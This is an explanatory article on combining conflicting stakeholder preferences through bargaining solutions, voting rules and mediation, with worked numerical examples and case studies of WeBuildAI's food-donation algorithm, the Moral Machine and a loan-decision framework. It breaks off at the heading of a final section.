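# Combining Conflicting Stakeholder Preferences into One Recommendation: Bargaining, Voting and Mediation in AI Systems

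## The basic ways to combine conflicting preferences

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the wishes of several people into one choice, or one ranking of the options. Two bodies of theory deal with it. Social choice theory, which goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, mostly concerns votes and rankings. Bargaining theory, which began with John Nash in 1950, concerns parties who can each refuse a deal, and it uses numbers to represent how much each party values each possible deal.

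A stakeholder is a person, group or institution whom a decision affects and whose preferences count as an input. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns several parties' preferences into one choice or ranking, and a compromise recommendation is the single output that a method proposes to parties who disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that an AI system that must give one answer to people who want different things has to use an aggregation rule, even if its designers never deliberately chose one.

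The rules are easiest to compare on one small case. Parties A, B and C must choose one of three options, P, Q or R. P is worth 10 to A, 9 to B and 1 to C. Q is worth 8, 6 and 4 respectively, and R is worth 5 to each. If they fail to agree, each gets zero.

### Scores and fallbacks

Utility is a number for how much a party values an option. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took the idea from von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory, which derives the number from choices between gambles. If A's utilities are 10 for P, 8 for Q and 0 for no deal, then A is indifferent between getting Q for certain and taking a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of P and a 20 per cent chance of no deal. Such choices determine the relative sizes of the gaps between A's scores but not their unit or zero, so multiplying all the scores by three, or adding seven to each, leaves them describing the same preferences.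 A survey rating out of ten might not be a utility in this sense.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if the parties reach no agreement. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out that it differs in kind from the options being negotiated, because any one party can bring about disagreement alone, while every option needs everyone's consent. An option that leaves any party worse off than they would be without an agreement is therefore hardly a serious candidate. Economists call the remaining options individually rational.

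They also reject any option that is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other option would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. A fourth plan worth (7, 6, 4) would fail this test, because Q gives A more and leaves B and C no worse off. P, Q and R pass both tests, but the rules differ in how they choose among them.

### Four rules, three answers

The utilitarian sum picks the option with the highest total utility. That is P, with 20, although C gets almost nothing from it.

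The maximin rule picks the option whose worst-off party does best, which is R. A and B give up a lot under R, and the rule puts no limit on how much. If Q were worth 80 to A instead of 8, maximin would still pick R, because C would still get 4 from Q and 5 from R. People often associate the rule with the philosopher John Rawls, though he applied it to basic social goods, not utility.

The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point and picks the option with the largest product. Writing uᵢ for party i's utility and dᵢ for its fallback, the rule maximises

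(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

over the individually rational options. With fallbacks of zero the products are 90, 192 and 125, so Q wins. What counts in a product is proportional change. Going from Q to P raises A's gain by a quarter and B's by a half but cuts C's by three quarters, and 1.25 × 1.5 × 0.25 comes to about 0.47, well under 1.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most that each party could hope for, aᵢ, which is its best score among the individually rational options. It then makes the smallest of the shares

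(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ)

as large as possible. A could get 10 at most, B 9 and C 5. Under Q they get 80, 67 and 80 per cent of that. Under P, C gets only 20 per cent, and under R, A gets only 50. So this rule also picks Q.

| Option | A | B | C | Sum | Lowest score | Product of gains | Smallest share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 1 | 90 | 0.20 |
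| Q | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 4 | **192** | **0.67** |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 | 0.50 |

### The axioms behind the product and the share

A product of gains looks like an arbitrary thing to maximise. Nash's case for it was indirect: he listed properties that a reasonable solution should have, and proved that only the product has them all. In the form that Kıbrıs gives, the properties are these:

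- Pareto optimality: the solution wastes nothing.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal amounts.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear and the chosen one is still there, it remains the choice.

The example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance permits dividing A's scores by 8, B's by 6 and C's by 4, so that Q becomes (1, 1, 1), with a total of 3. P becomes (1.25, 1.5, 0.25), which also totals 3, and R totals about 2.7, so no option exceeds 3. A larger menu containing every way of sharing out a total of at most 3 is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require choosing (1, 1, 1) from it. The real menu is part of this larger one and contains Q, so by contraction independence Q is also its solution.

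Most of the controversy concerns the last axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the other three and replaced it with a condition Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity, which says that a party should not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' best possible gains stay the same. For two parties, their rule is the only one that satisfies these four conditions.

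Adding a fourth option to the example shows how the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky methods differ. Suppose the option is U, worth (10, 8, 3), which leaves every party's best possible gain unchanged. The Nash product of U is 240, so the Nash choice moves from Q to U, and C's gain drops from 4 to 3 simply because the group has more to choose from. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice stays at Q. Now suppose the option is T instead, worth (1, 1, 15). Nobody would pick T as a compromise, and the Nash choice stays at Q. But T raises C's best possible gain to 15, so the 4 that C gets from Q is now a small share of it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice moves to R. Whether T should matter depends on whether one thinks a party's unrealistic best case gives it any claim on the others. There are decent arguments both ways, and the question can't be settled mathematically.

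Both theorems assume that parties can also agree on lotteries between options, which a menu of only three options does not allow. In the example, Q still wins under the Nash solution when lotteries are allowed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes a lottery with a one-in-seven chance of P and otherwise Q, which raises the smallest share to 71 per cent. Some lotteries that include R also reach 71 per cent but give A less, so the formula alone can produce a tie when there are three parties. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the rule to larger groups and modified it to raise the smallest share first, then the next smallest, and so on. This breaks the tie in favour of the lottery without R.

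Without the symmetry condition, Nash's list also allows weighted versions, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining power. For example, an arbitrator who cubes C's gain gets a product of 3,072 for Q and 3,125 for R, and so picks R.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose C's scores triple, making P, Q and R worth 3, 12 and 15 to C. The totals become 22, 26 and 25, so the utilitarian choice changes from P to Q. The maximin choice also changes to Q, since the lowest scores are now 3, 6 and 5. The Nash products all triple, so their order stays the same, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky shares do not change.

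Whether the tripling should change the answer depends on what it means. If C merely used a bigger scale, the new answer is an artefact of that scale. If C cares three times as much as everyone had thought, ignoring it looks callous. Telling these cases apart requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, which economists have long doubted anyone can make. Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem comes up below, wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, 2014).

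The rules require different kinds of comparison between people. According to the philosopher Christian List's *Social Choice Theory*, the sum requires comparable units, so that one can say A's gain from a switch is twice B's loss. Maximin requires comparable levels, so that one can say who is worst off, but it doesn't use the size of the gaps. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky require neither, which is an advantage when only people's own ratings are available, but it means that neither rule can account for one party having far more at stake than the rest.

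A common fix is to put every party on the same scale before adding, but the winner can depend on how that scale is set. If 0 means no deal and 1 means a party's favourite option, the totals for P, Q and R are 2.20, 2.27 and 2.06, so Q wins. If 0 instead means the party's least favourite option, the totals are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.00, so P wins. Both scales look neutral, but each implies a view about how much each party's claims should count. List suggests that comparisons between parties are easier to defend when welfare means resources or other observable goods than when it means private feelings. That seems right, though a party's resources may be a poor guide to what it objects to.

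Another limit of all four rules is that they use only the scores and fallbacks, so two disputes with the same numbers get the same solution, whatever the disputes are about. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this. C's low score for P might reflect a medical need, a broken promise or spite, and the solution would be the same in each case.

### Better fallbacks and false scores

If C's fallback rises from 0 to 3.5, perhaps because C has found another partner, C would reject P, which is worth only 1 to C. Q gives gains of 8, 6 and 0.5, with a product of 24, while R gives 5, 5 and 1.5, with a product of 37.5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices both move to R, even though the three options and everyone's opinions of them are unchanged. The Nash choice switches once C's fallback passes about 2.9, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice switches at about 2.3.

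The plain utilitarian sum does not account for fallbacks, so it would still recommend P, which C will refuse. Removing the options that someone would refuse before summing leaves Q with the highest total.

Whether this seems reasonable depends on what a bargaining rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes rules that describe how negotiations end from rules that prescribe an outcome, as an arbitrator might. The shift to R is plausible as a description, since people with good alternatives do get better terms. It is more awkward as a prescription, because the Nash solution tends to give a desperate party less on account of its low fallback. Whoever sets the disagreement point is therefore making a substantive choice, and in many disputes over values it is unclear what "no agreement" would even mean.

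Scores usually come from the parties, who may engage in strategic misreporting, which means stating false preferences to get a better outcome. If fallbacks are again zero and C claims that Q is worth 2 instead of 4, the product for Q falls from 192 to 96. R then wins with 125, and C gets 5 instead of the 4 that honesty would have brought. The same lie works against Kalai-Smorodinsky. It doesn't work against the sum, but a bigger lie does. On a scale from 0 to 10, C can score R at 10 and P at 0, which makes the totals for P, Q and R 19, 18 and 20, so R wins. Under maximin, A prefers Q to R and can get Q by claiming that R is worth only 3.

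A subtler way for a party to gain is to misrepresent its attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff rate between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is a rate of one half. If the country is cautious, so that its utility is the square root of the rate, the Nash solution drops to one third, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. Because caution gets a party a worse deal, each side does better by acting bolder than it is. When both do so over a single divisible good, the Nash rule splits it equally.

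### Rankings, cycles and what the theorems forbid

Voting rules avoid some of these problems because they need less information. A ranked ballot records only the order of the options, so there are no units to compare and no intensities to exaggerate. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. A and B rank P over Q over R, and C ranks them in reverse. P gets 4 points, Q 3 and R 2, so Borda picks P, the same option as the sum.

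Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with deep support. This is only a tendency, since here Borda picks the one option that C ranks last. The result also depends on which other options are included. If we add two slightly worse copies of Q, which everyone ranks just below the original, Q now beats P by 9 points to 8, even though nobody has changed their preference between P and Q.

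Pairwise majority voting avoids that problem, because the contest between two options depends only on how people rank those two. It has a worse one, which Condorcet found. Take three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 ranks x over y over z.
- Voter 2 ranks y over z over x.
- Voter 3 ranks z over x over y.

Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another one.

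Different voting rules resolve such a cycle differently. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a set of 23 ballots on three options for which three respected methods produce three different winners. The methods are the Borda count; instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and recounts; and ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle.

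Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule might escape all this. His theorem concerns rules that turn rankings of three or more options, from two or more people, into one group ranking, and he imposed five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its output is always a proper ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
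- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting violates the condition against cycles, and the Borda count violates the condition about pairs, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The theorem's assumptions are open to challenge, and it does not show that group decisions are meaningless or that all rules are equally bad. One assumption is that preferences can take any shape. If the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point, preferences are single-peaked, and majority voting produces no cycles so long as the number of voters is odd. The preferences over P, Q and R are single-peaked, and P beats each of the others by two votes to one, although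 this result does not satisfy C.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that people's rankings are the only information available. List traces the impossibility to the lack of interpersonal comparison. If units of utility can be compared between people, the sum satisfies the counterparts of Arrow's conditions, and if levels can be compared, maximin does. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels does not remove the impossibility if those strengths can't be compared between people. The Nash product doesn't need such comparisons because it measures every option against the disagreement point, but Arrow's independence condition doesn't allow the ranking of two options to depend on a third.

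The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that work for every possible set of rankings, always produce exactly one winner, and can choose among at least three options. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or sometimes gives a voter a better result for submitting a false ranking. List gives an example with fifteen voters and the Borda count. If one voter submits their honest ranking of y, x, z, w, then z beats x by 52 points to 51. If that voter instead submits x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 52 to 51, which the voter prefers.

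This result can also be avoided in some cases. Majority voting is proof against lying when there are only two options or when preferences are single-peaked, so in the example C cannot dislodge P by casting a false ballot. The theorem also doesn't imply that lying is common. To lie well, a voter has to know a good deal about the other ballots, and for some rules the computation is very hard. C needed only simple arithmetic to choose a false score for Q, but did have to know what A and B had reported.

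Groups often disagree about reasons as well as outcomes, and when they do, majorities can go wrong in a way that no single ranking shows. In the standard example, which List retells, a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if the defendant had a contractual duty and broke it.

| | Was there a duty? | Did the defendant break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
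| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, the majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The court can vote on the premises and deduce liability from them, or it can vote on liability directly and reach a verdict that contradicts its own findings. A group that has to publish its reasons along with its decision must overrule some majority either way.

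### Negotiation as a procedure

The methods so far compute an answer from fixed options and fixed preferences. In a negotiation, the parties make offers, refuse them, and explain themselves. They may come up with an option like U that was on nobody's list, and their scores can change along the way. A mediator is a person or system that proposes agreements without being one of the parties. It can help with all of this but can't impose the result, whereas an aggregation rule produces its output whether or not C would have agreed.

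Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two connected ways to reach a solution: lay down axioms, or model the negotiators' moves and see where rational players end up. The best-known model of these moves is in Rubinstein's (1982) *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players divide a pie. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds.

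Delay drives the players to settle. Suppose a share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now, and let x be the share that a proposer can keep. The other player will accept 1 − x if it is as good as waiting a round and then keeping x as proposer. So 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9 the first proposer keeps 53 per cent; at 0.99 it is barely more than half. As the players become more patient, the advantage of going first disappears. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the outcome then approaches the Nash bargaining solution, even in problems more complex than dividing a pie, so two self-interested players would roughly reach that solution without knowing Nash's axioms.

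However, the match depends on what the players lose by waiting. Rubinstein proved that if each player loses a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of the pie, a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player takes everything.

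## A food charity where models of stakeholders vote

Bargaining and voting both require parties to state their preferences again for every new decision, which is impractical for an organisation that makes the same kind of choice dozens of times a day. One way round this is virtual democracy, in which researchers train a model of each stakeholder's preferences. For each new case, the models rank the options and a voting rule combines the rankings. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, built with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that moves surplus food from shops and caterers to places such as food pantries and shelters.

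When a donor calls, a dispatcher at the charity picks a recipient organisation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and often picked whichever recipient was convenient, so 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods get less food. The staff were unsure how to balance volunteers' time against the needs of poorer neighbourhoods.

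### Building a model of each participant

The work took a year and began with 23 participants: the three staff who oversaw matching, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Apart from the staff, they had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

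The researchers drew the factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping those that came up most often and had reliable data. The factors were travel time, the type of food, the recipient's size, how long ago it last received a donation, how many donations it had received recently, and the poverty, income and food access of its neighbourhood.

Each participant then compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and chose which should get the donation. From these answers a program estimated a weight for each factor. If x lists a recipient's factors and β the participant's weights, the recipient's score is β·x, the sum of each factor times its weight. The method assumes that people judge with some random error, so that the probability of choosing x over z is

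Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a score gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large gap into near certainty. Suppose a participant gives poverty a weight of 2 and travel time a weight of −1, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A recipient with poverty 0.8 and travel time 0.6 scores 1.0, and one with poverty 0.3 and travel time 0.1 scores 0.5. The model predicts that this participant would choose the poorer, more distant one about 69 per cent of the time.

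In a later session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor directly. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. The researchers then showed each person both models without revealing which was which, along with the cases where the models disagreed, and asked which one better represented their beliefs. Of the fifteen people who got this far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched an average of 83 per cent of people's answers and the written rules matched 78 per cent, but one volunteer's learned model matched only 56 per cent.

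The director of a shelter and pantry kept his written rules, although they predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that comparisons made her think about daily operations, so her learned model gave more weight to travel time, while her written rules gave more weight to poverty and income. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. It is hard to say which model reflected her real preference, and a different way of asking might have given the charity a different algorithm.

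### Who gets how many votes

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought some groups should count for more than others. The researchers averaged the shares participants proposed and split each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of votes (%) | Votes per model, out of 100 |
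|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Of the fifteen people who completed the sessions, thirteen gave staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and see all of it. Fourteen, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last. One employee's model therefore counts about five times as much as a pantry's.

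Under Borda, the staff models can decide the outcome with 46 per cent of the votes. Suppose there are three candidates, the staff models rank X over Z over Y, and all the other models rank Y over X over Z. X wins with 146 points to Y's 108, even though 54 per cent of the votes put Y above X.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that a group should settle such weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. WeBuildAI partly did this by asking the participants to propose weights. But averaging their proposals is itself an aggregation rule, and somebody had to choose it and decide whose proposals to include, because even a democratic process needs a person with authority to start it.

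### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual choices and with random allocation. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 if one recipient gets them all.

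| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. This is a good result, but it is limited evidence about voting itself. Random allocation was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, and Lee and colleagues attribute part of the dispatchers' skew to picking recipients they remembered from recent deliveries. Any program that kept track of past donations might have corrected that. The test didn't compare the algorithm with a simple formula, such as distance plus time since the last donation, which would have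 shown what the 23 models added. It was also a simulation, in which recipients couldn't turn down food and volunteers couldn't decline trips.

In interviews, participants described the process as fair, and eight came to see the charity more favourably. Most were glad that a dispatcher made the final choice from the twelve recipients the system recommended. The screen showed how each stakeholder group's models had ranked every recommended recipient. One employee learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access, although she still called the algorithm fair.

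### Why Borda copes with bad predictions

The votes come from models that are sometimes wrong, so it matters how much a few mistakes can change the outcome. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the probability of predicting a given ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the voter's true ranking and φ is a noise level between 0 and 1. Predictions are therefore more likely to swap two options that are next to each other in the true ranking than two that are far apart.

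They proved that if one option leads another by a moderate margin in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that no such guarantee holds for rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever these form no cycle. In an example modelled on their proof, 100 voters rank 40 recipients. Fifty-five voters rank X first and Y second, and the other 45 rank Y first and X last, so X beats Y by 55 to 45. If the models wrongly swap X and Y for a fifth of the 55, which is an easy mistake because those voters rank them next to each other, Y wins by 56 to 44. The models of the other 45 voters almost never make the opposite mistake, because they would have to move X up 39 places.

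Under the Borda count, each of those eleven mistakes moves only one point from X to Y. Y leads by 3,845 points to 2,145 on the true rankings and by 3,856 to 2,134 on the predicted ones. Robustness here means only that the winner is the same in both cases. Most of the voters preferred X, and the theorem does not establish whether Y deserved to win.

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Kahng and colleagues found no reversals at low noise (φ up to 0.3). At higher noise, reversals became rapidly rarer as the gap in scores grew. The charity's system had far fewer voters, and because three staff models held 46 per cent of the votes, random errors would average out only about as well as among twelve equal voters. The proof also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If every model omits a factor that people care about, or if pairwise comparisons lead everyone to overweight travel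 time, the errors all go in the same direction and adding voters doesn't cancel them out.

Lee and colleagues also thought it "virtually impossible" for individuals to gain by strategic misreporting, because each model is used in many unpredictable decisions. That seems too strong. A small pantry stays small from one donation to the next, so it could favour itself every time by giving points for small size, although with 3 votes in 100 it wouldn't gain much.

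### The Moral Machine system

WeBuildAI's method of learning from comparisons came from an earlier and much larger project. The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these answers to build models of 1,303,778 people. The models had 23 factors, such as the number of victims, whether they were crossing legally, and how many were women, athletes, doctors or dogs.

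A self-driving car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model in advance. The car would pick the option that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers proved that when the averaged model represents the voters, nearly all common voting rules, including Borda, accept that option as a winner, so it doesn't matter which of these rules is used.

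Averaging the weights is convenient, but it is already an aggregation rule. An option's score under the average weights is the average of its scores under everyone's own weights, so picking the highest-scoring option maximizes the sum of the learned scores, as a utilitarian rule would. That sum requires comparable units, but each person's scores are measured relative to the size of their own random error. Someone who answers consistently therefore gets larger weights, and more influence, than someone who wavers. WeBuildAI avoids this problem because each model contributes only a ranking.

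*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examined how averaging affects minorities. For example, if 70 per cent of voters care only about one factor and 30 per cent only about another, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the two factors conflict, the minority gets its way only if its factor differs between the options by more than 2.3 times as much as the majority's. If differences of every size up to some maximum are equally likely, that happens in about 21 per cent of conflicts, which is less than the minority's share of voters. A majority vote on each dilemma, however, would never give the minority its way in a conflict.

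In tests, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the separate models in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. This shows that averaging lost little, but not that the models matched what people wanted, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases. Each person's model was probably rough, since it estimated 23 weights from about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 factors and 30 answers per voter, the method found the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time.

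Noothigattu and colleagues called their implementation a proof of concept, for use only when every technical and legal solution had failed. They conceded that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious. Later work such as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) developed the theory, but the system does not seem to have been installed in any car.

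### Whether a model can consent

A prediction of how someone would vote is evidence about their preferences, but it does not show that they accept the outcome or agreed to let a program vote for them. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that asking people each time would be ideal and describe the models as a proxy.

The best reply is that people often authorise proxies without approving each vote in advance. The fifteen participants who tested, corrected and chose their models in Pittsburgh did something close to this. But all 23 models voted in the final algorithm, including those of eight people who had left before participants reviewed their models. Four of the eight were donors, so most of the donors' votes came from models the donors had never checked.

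Visitors to the Moral Machine authorised much less. Someone who answered its thirteen puzzles out of curiosity was not voting on how cars should behave. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad, one of the website's creators, described its purpose as purely descriptive, but that he and others then used the answers to propose automated decisions.

More accurate models would not remove the objection. The shelter director rejected the model that better predicted his choices because he didn't want those choices to represent him.

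### Participation washing and what came after

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultation that lends legitimacy to a decision whose terms the organiser has already set. Many of the terms in Pittsburgh were set before the participants joined. The charity wanted an algorithm, and the researchers chose the Borda count, the stakeholder groups and the measures of success. When the researchers asked participants about alternatives to Borda, three struggled to think of any. Bachmann and colleagues hold that the first collective decision should be whether to build a system at all, which was not on the agenda in Pittsburgh.

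The rise in goodwill is also hard to interpret, because a consultation that changed nothing could produce it too. One donor judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Still, participants had real influence within narrow limits. The factors came from interviews with stakeholders, participants set both their priorities and the voting weights, and the screen showed dispatchers where the other groups disagreed with staff. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their own views might have affected the results, and they planned to include clients and to let participants comment on the factors.

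They also planned to deploy the system, but the charity's dispatchers later received a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes this tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which was released some time after October 2023 on the software platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue. It removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are near the donor or haven't had a donation for a while. Food Rescue Hero credits research with Lee for helping to identify the factors, but doesn't describe any stakeholder models or voting.

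Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the staff's models weighted most heavily. Neighbourhood need, which the dissenting volunteer wanted to count for more, is missing from the ranking. Food Rescue Hero says the data on food insecurity have gaps in some of the regions it serves, and it hopes to add the data later. That reason is sensible, but the other groups still get less of what they asked for than the 2019 algorithm gave them.

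The simple tool may still work well. In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the quarter of sites that had received the fewest. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this the tool caused, since deliveries to the least-served sites tend to rise anyway. Ridge also argues that dispatchers should keep the final decision because they know, for example, which shelter is full on a rainy night. *The Right to AI* (2025) still cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can align algorithms with local values, and warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible.

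## Loan decisions that balance bank, applicant and regulator

The food charity's system combined rankings, so a voting rule was enough. A designer who can put a number on each party's gain can use bargaining rules instead. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a framework that treats these rules as interchangeable software components, and tries it on loan applications and a health programme for infants. The paper argues that ordinary decision software focuses on predicting an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and neglects the different interests of the parties with a stake in the decision.

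### From a forecast to a recommendation

The framework starts with records of past cases. One model learns to predict the outcome of a case from its features. For each stakeholder, a separate reward model learns how much that party would value each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the two gives stakeholder i's expected reward from action a:

E[Rᵢ(a)] = Σ P(o) × Rᵢ(a, o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and P(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o. Computing this sum for each pair of stakeholder and action gives a small table of expected rewards.

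A compromise function is a rule that turns this table into a decision. It gives each action a score based on the stakeholders' expected rewards and then picks the action with the best score. Vineis and colleagues include the utilitarian sum, maximin, the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, along with two rules from other fields:

- Proportional fairness, from research on sharing capacity in communication networks, adds up the logarithms of the rewards. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so this rule picks the same action as the Nash solution with every fallback at zero.
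- Compromise programming measures how far an action falls short of each party's best possible reward uᵢ*, and picks the action with the smallest √Σ wᵢ(uᵢ* − E[Rᵢ(a)])². The w's are optional weights on the parties. Because of the squaring, one big disappointment counts for more than several small ones.

The candidates also include simpler strategies, such as acting on the most likely outcome or maximising one stakeholder's reward. The program runs every candidate on past cases held back from training and measures the results on several metrics, such as profit, accuracy and equal treatment of groups. It rescales each metric so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, multiplies each score by a weight the user has chosen, and adds up the results for each candidate. The program then uses the candidate with the highest total to decide all new cases.

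### One loan worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. An applicant has a 30 per cent chance of repaying in full, a 50 per cent chance of repaying in part and a 20 per cent chance of repaying nothing. For simplicity, these chances are the same for a full loan and a smaller one.

The bank's reward from a full loan is 1 if the applicant repays everything and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.30. A smaller loan gives the bank rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three outcomes, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50. Refusing gives the bank a reward of 0.60 regardless of how much the applicant would have repaid. The table adds made-up expected rewards for the applicant and the regulator, and sets all fallbacks to zero.

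| | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Applicant | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Regulator | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sum | **1.70** | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Lowest reward (maximin) | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| Product (Nash, proportional fairness) | 0.144 | **0.150** | 0.018 |
| Smallest share of best reward (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0.50 | **0.63** | 0.13 |
| Distance from best rewards (compromise programming) | **0.30** | 0.32 | 0.76 |

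The sum and compromise programming pick the full loan, and the other rules pick the smaller one. Some margins are thin. If the estimate of the bank's reward from a full loan rose from 0.30 to 0.32, the Nash product would be 0.154 and the Nash choice would switch to the full loan.

Setting the fallbacks to zero is also questionable. If the parties to a loan don't agree, the bank doesn't lend, so the natural fallback is refusal, worth 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Either loan leaves the bank worse off than refusal, so refusal is the only option it would accept. The Nash choice then becomes refusal, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula can't be computed because it divides by the bank's best possible gain, which is now zero. So the same table can justify any of the three actions, and the fallback determines whether the bank has a veto. Vineis and colleagues include fallbacks in both formulas but do not state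 which values they used in their tests.

Having only three fixed loan actions also rules out lotteries between options, which both solutions need, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also states. If the example allowed lotteries, the Nash solution would give the applicant a 42 per cent chance of the full loan and otherwise the smaller one, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would lower that chance to 29 per cent. Few lenders would decide a loan at random, but they could offer amounts between the smaller loan and the full one, which would serve much the same purpose.

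### The loan and infant-health tests

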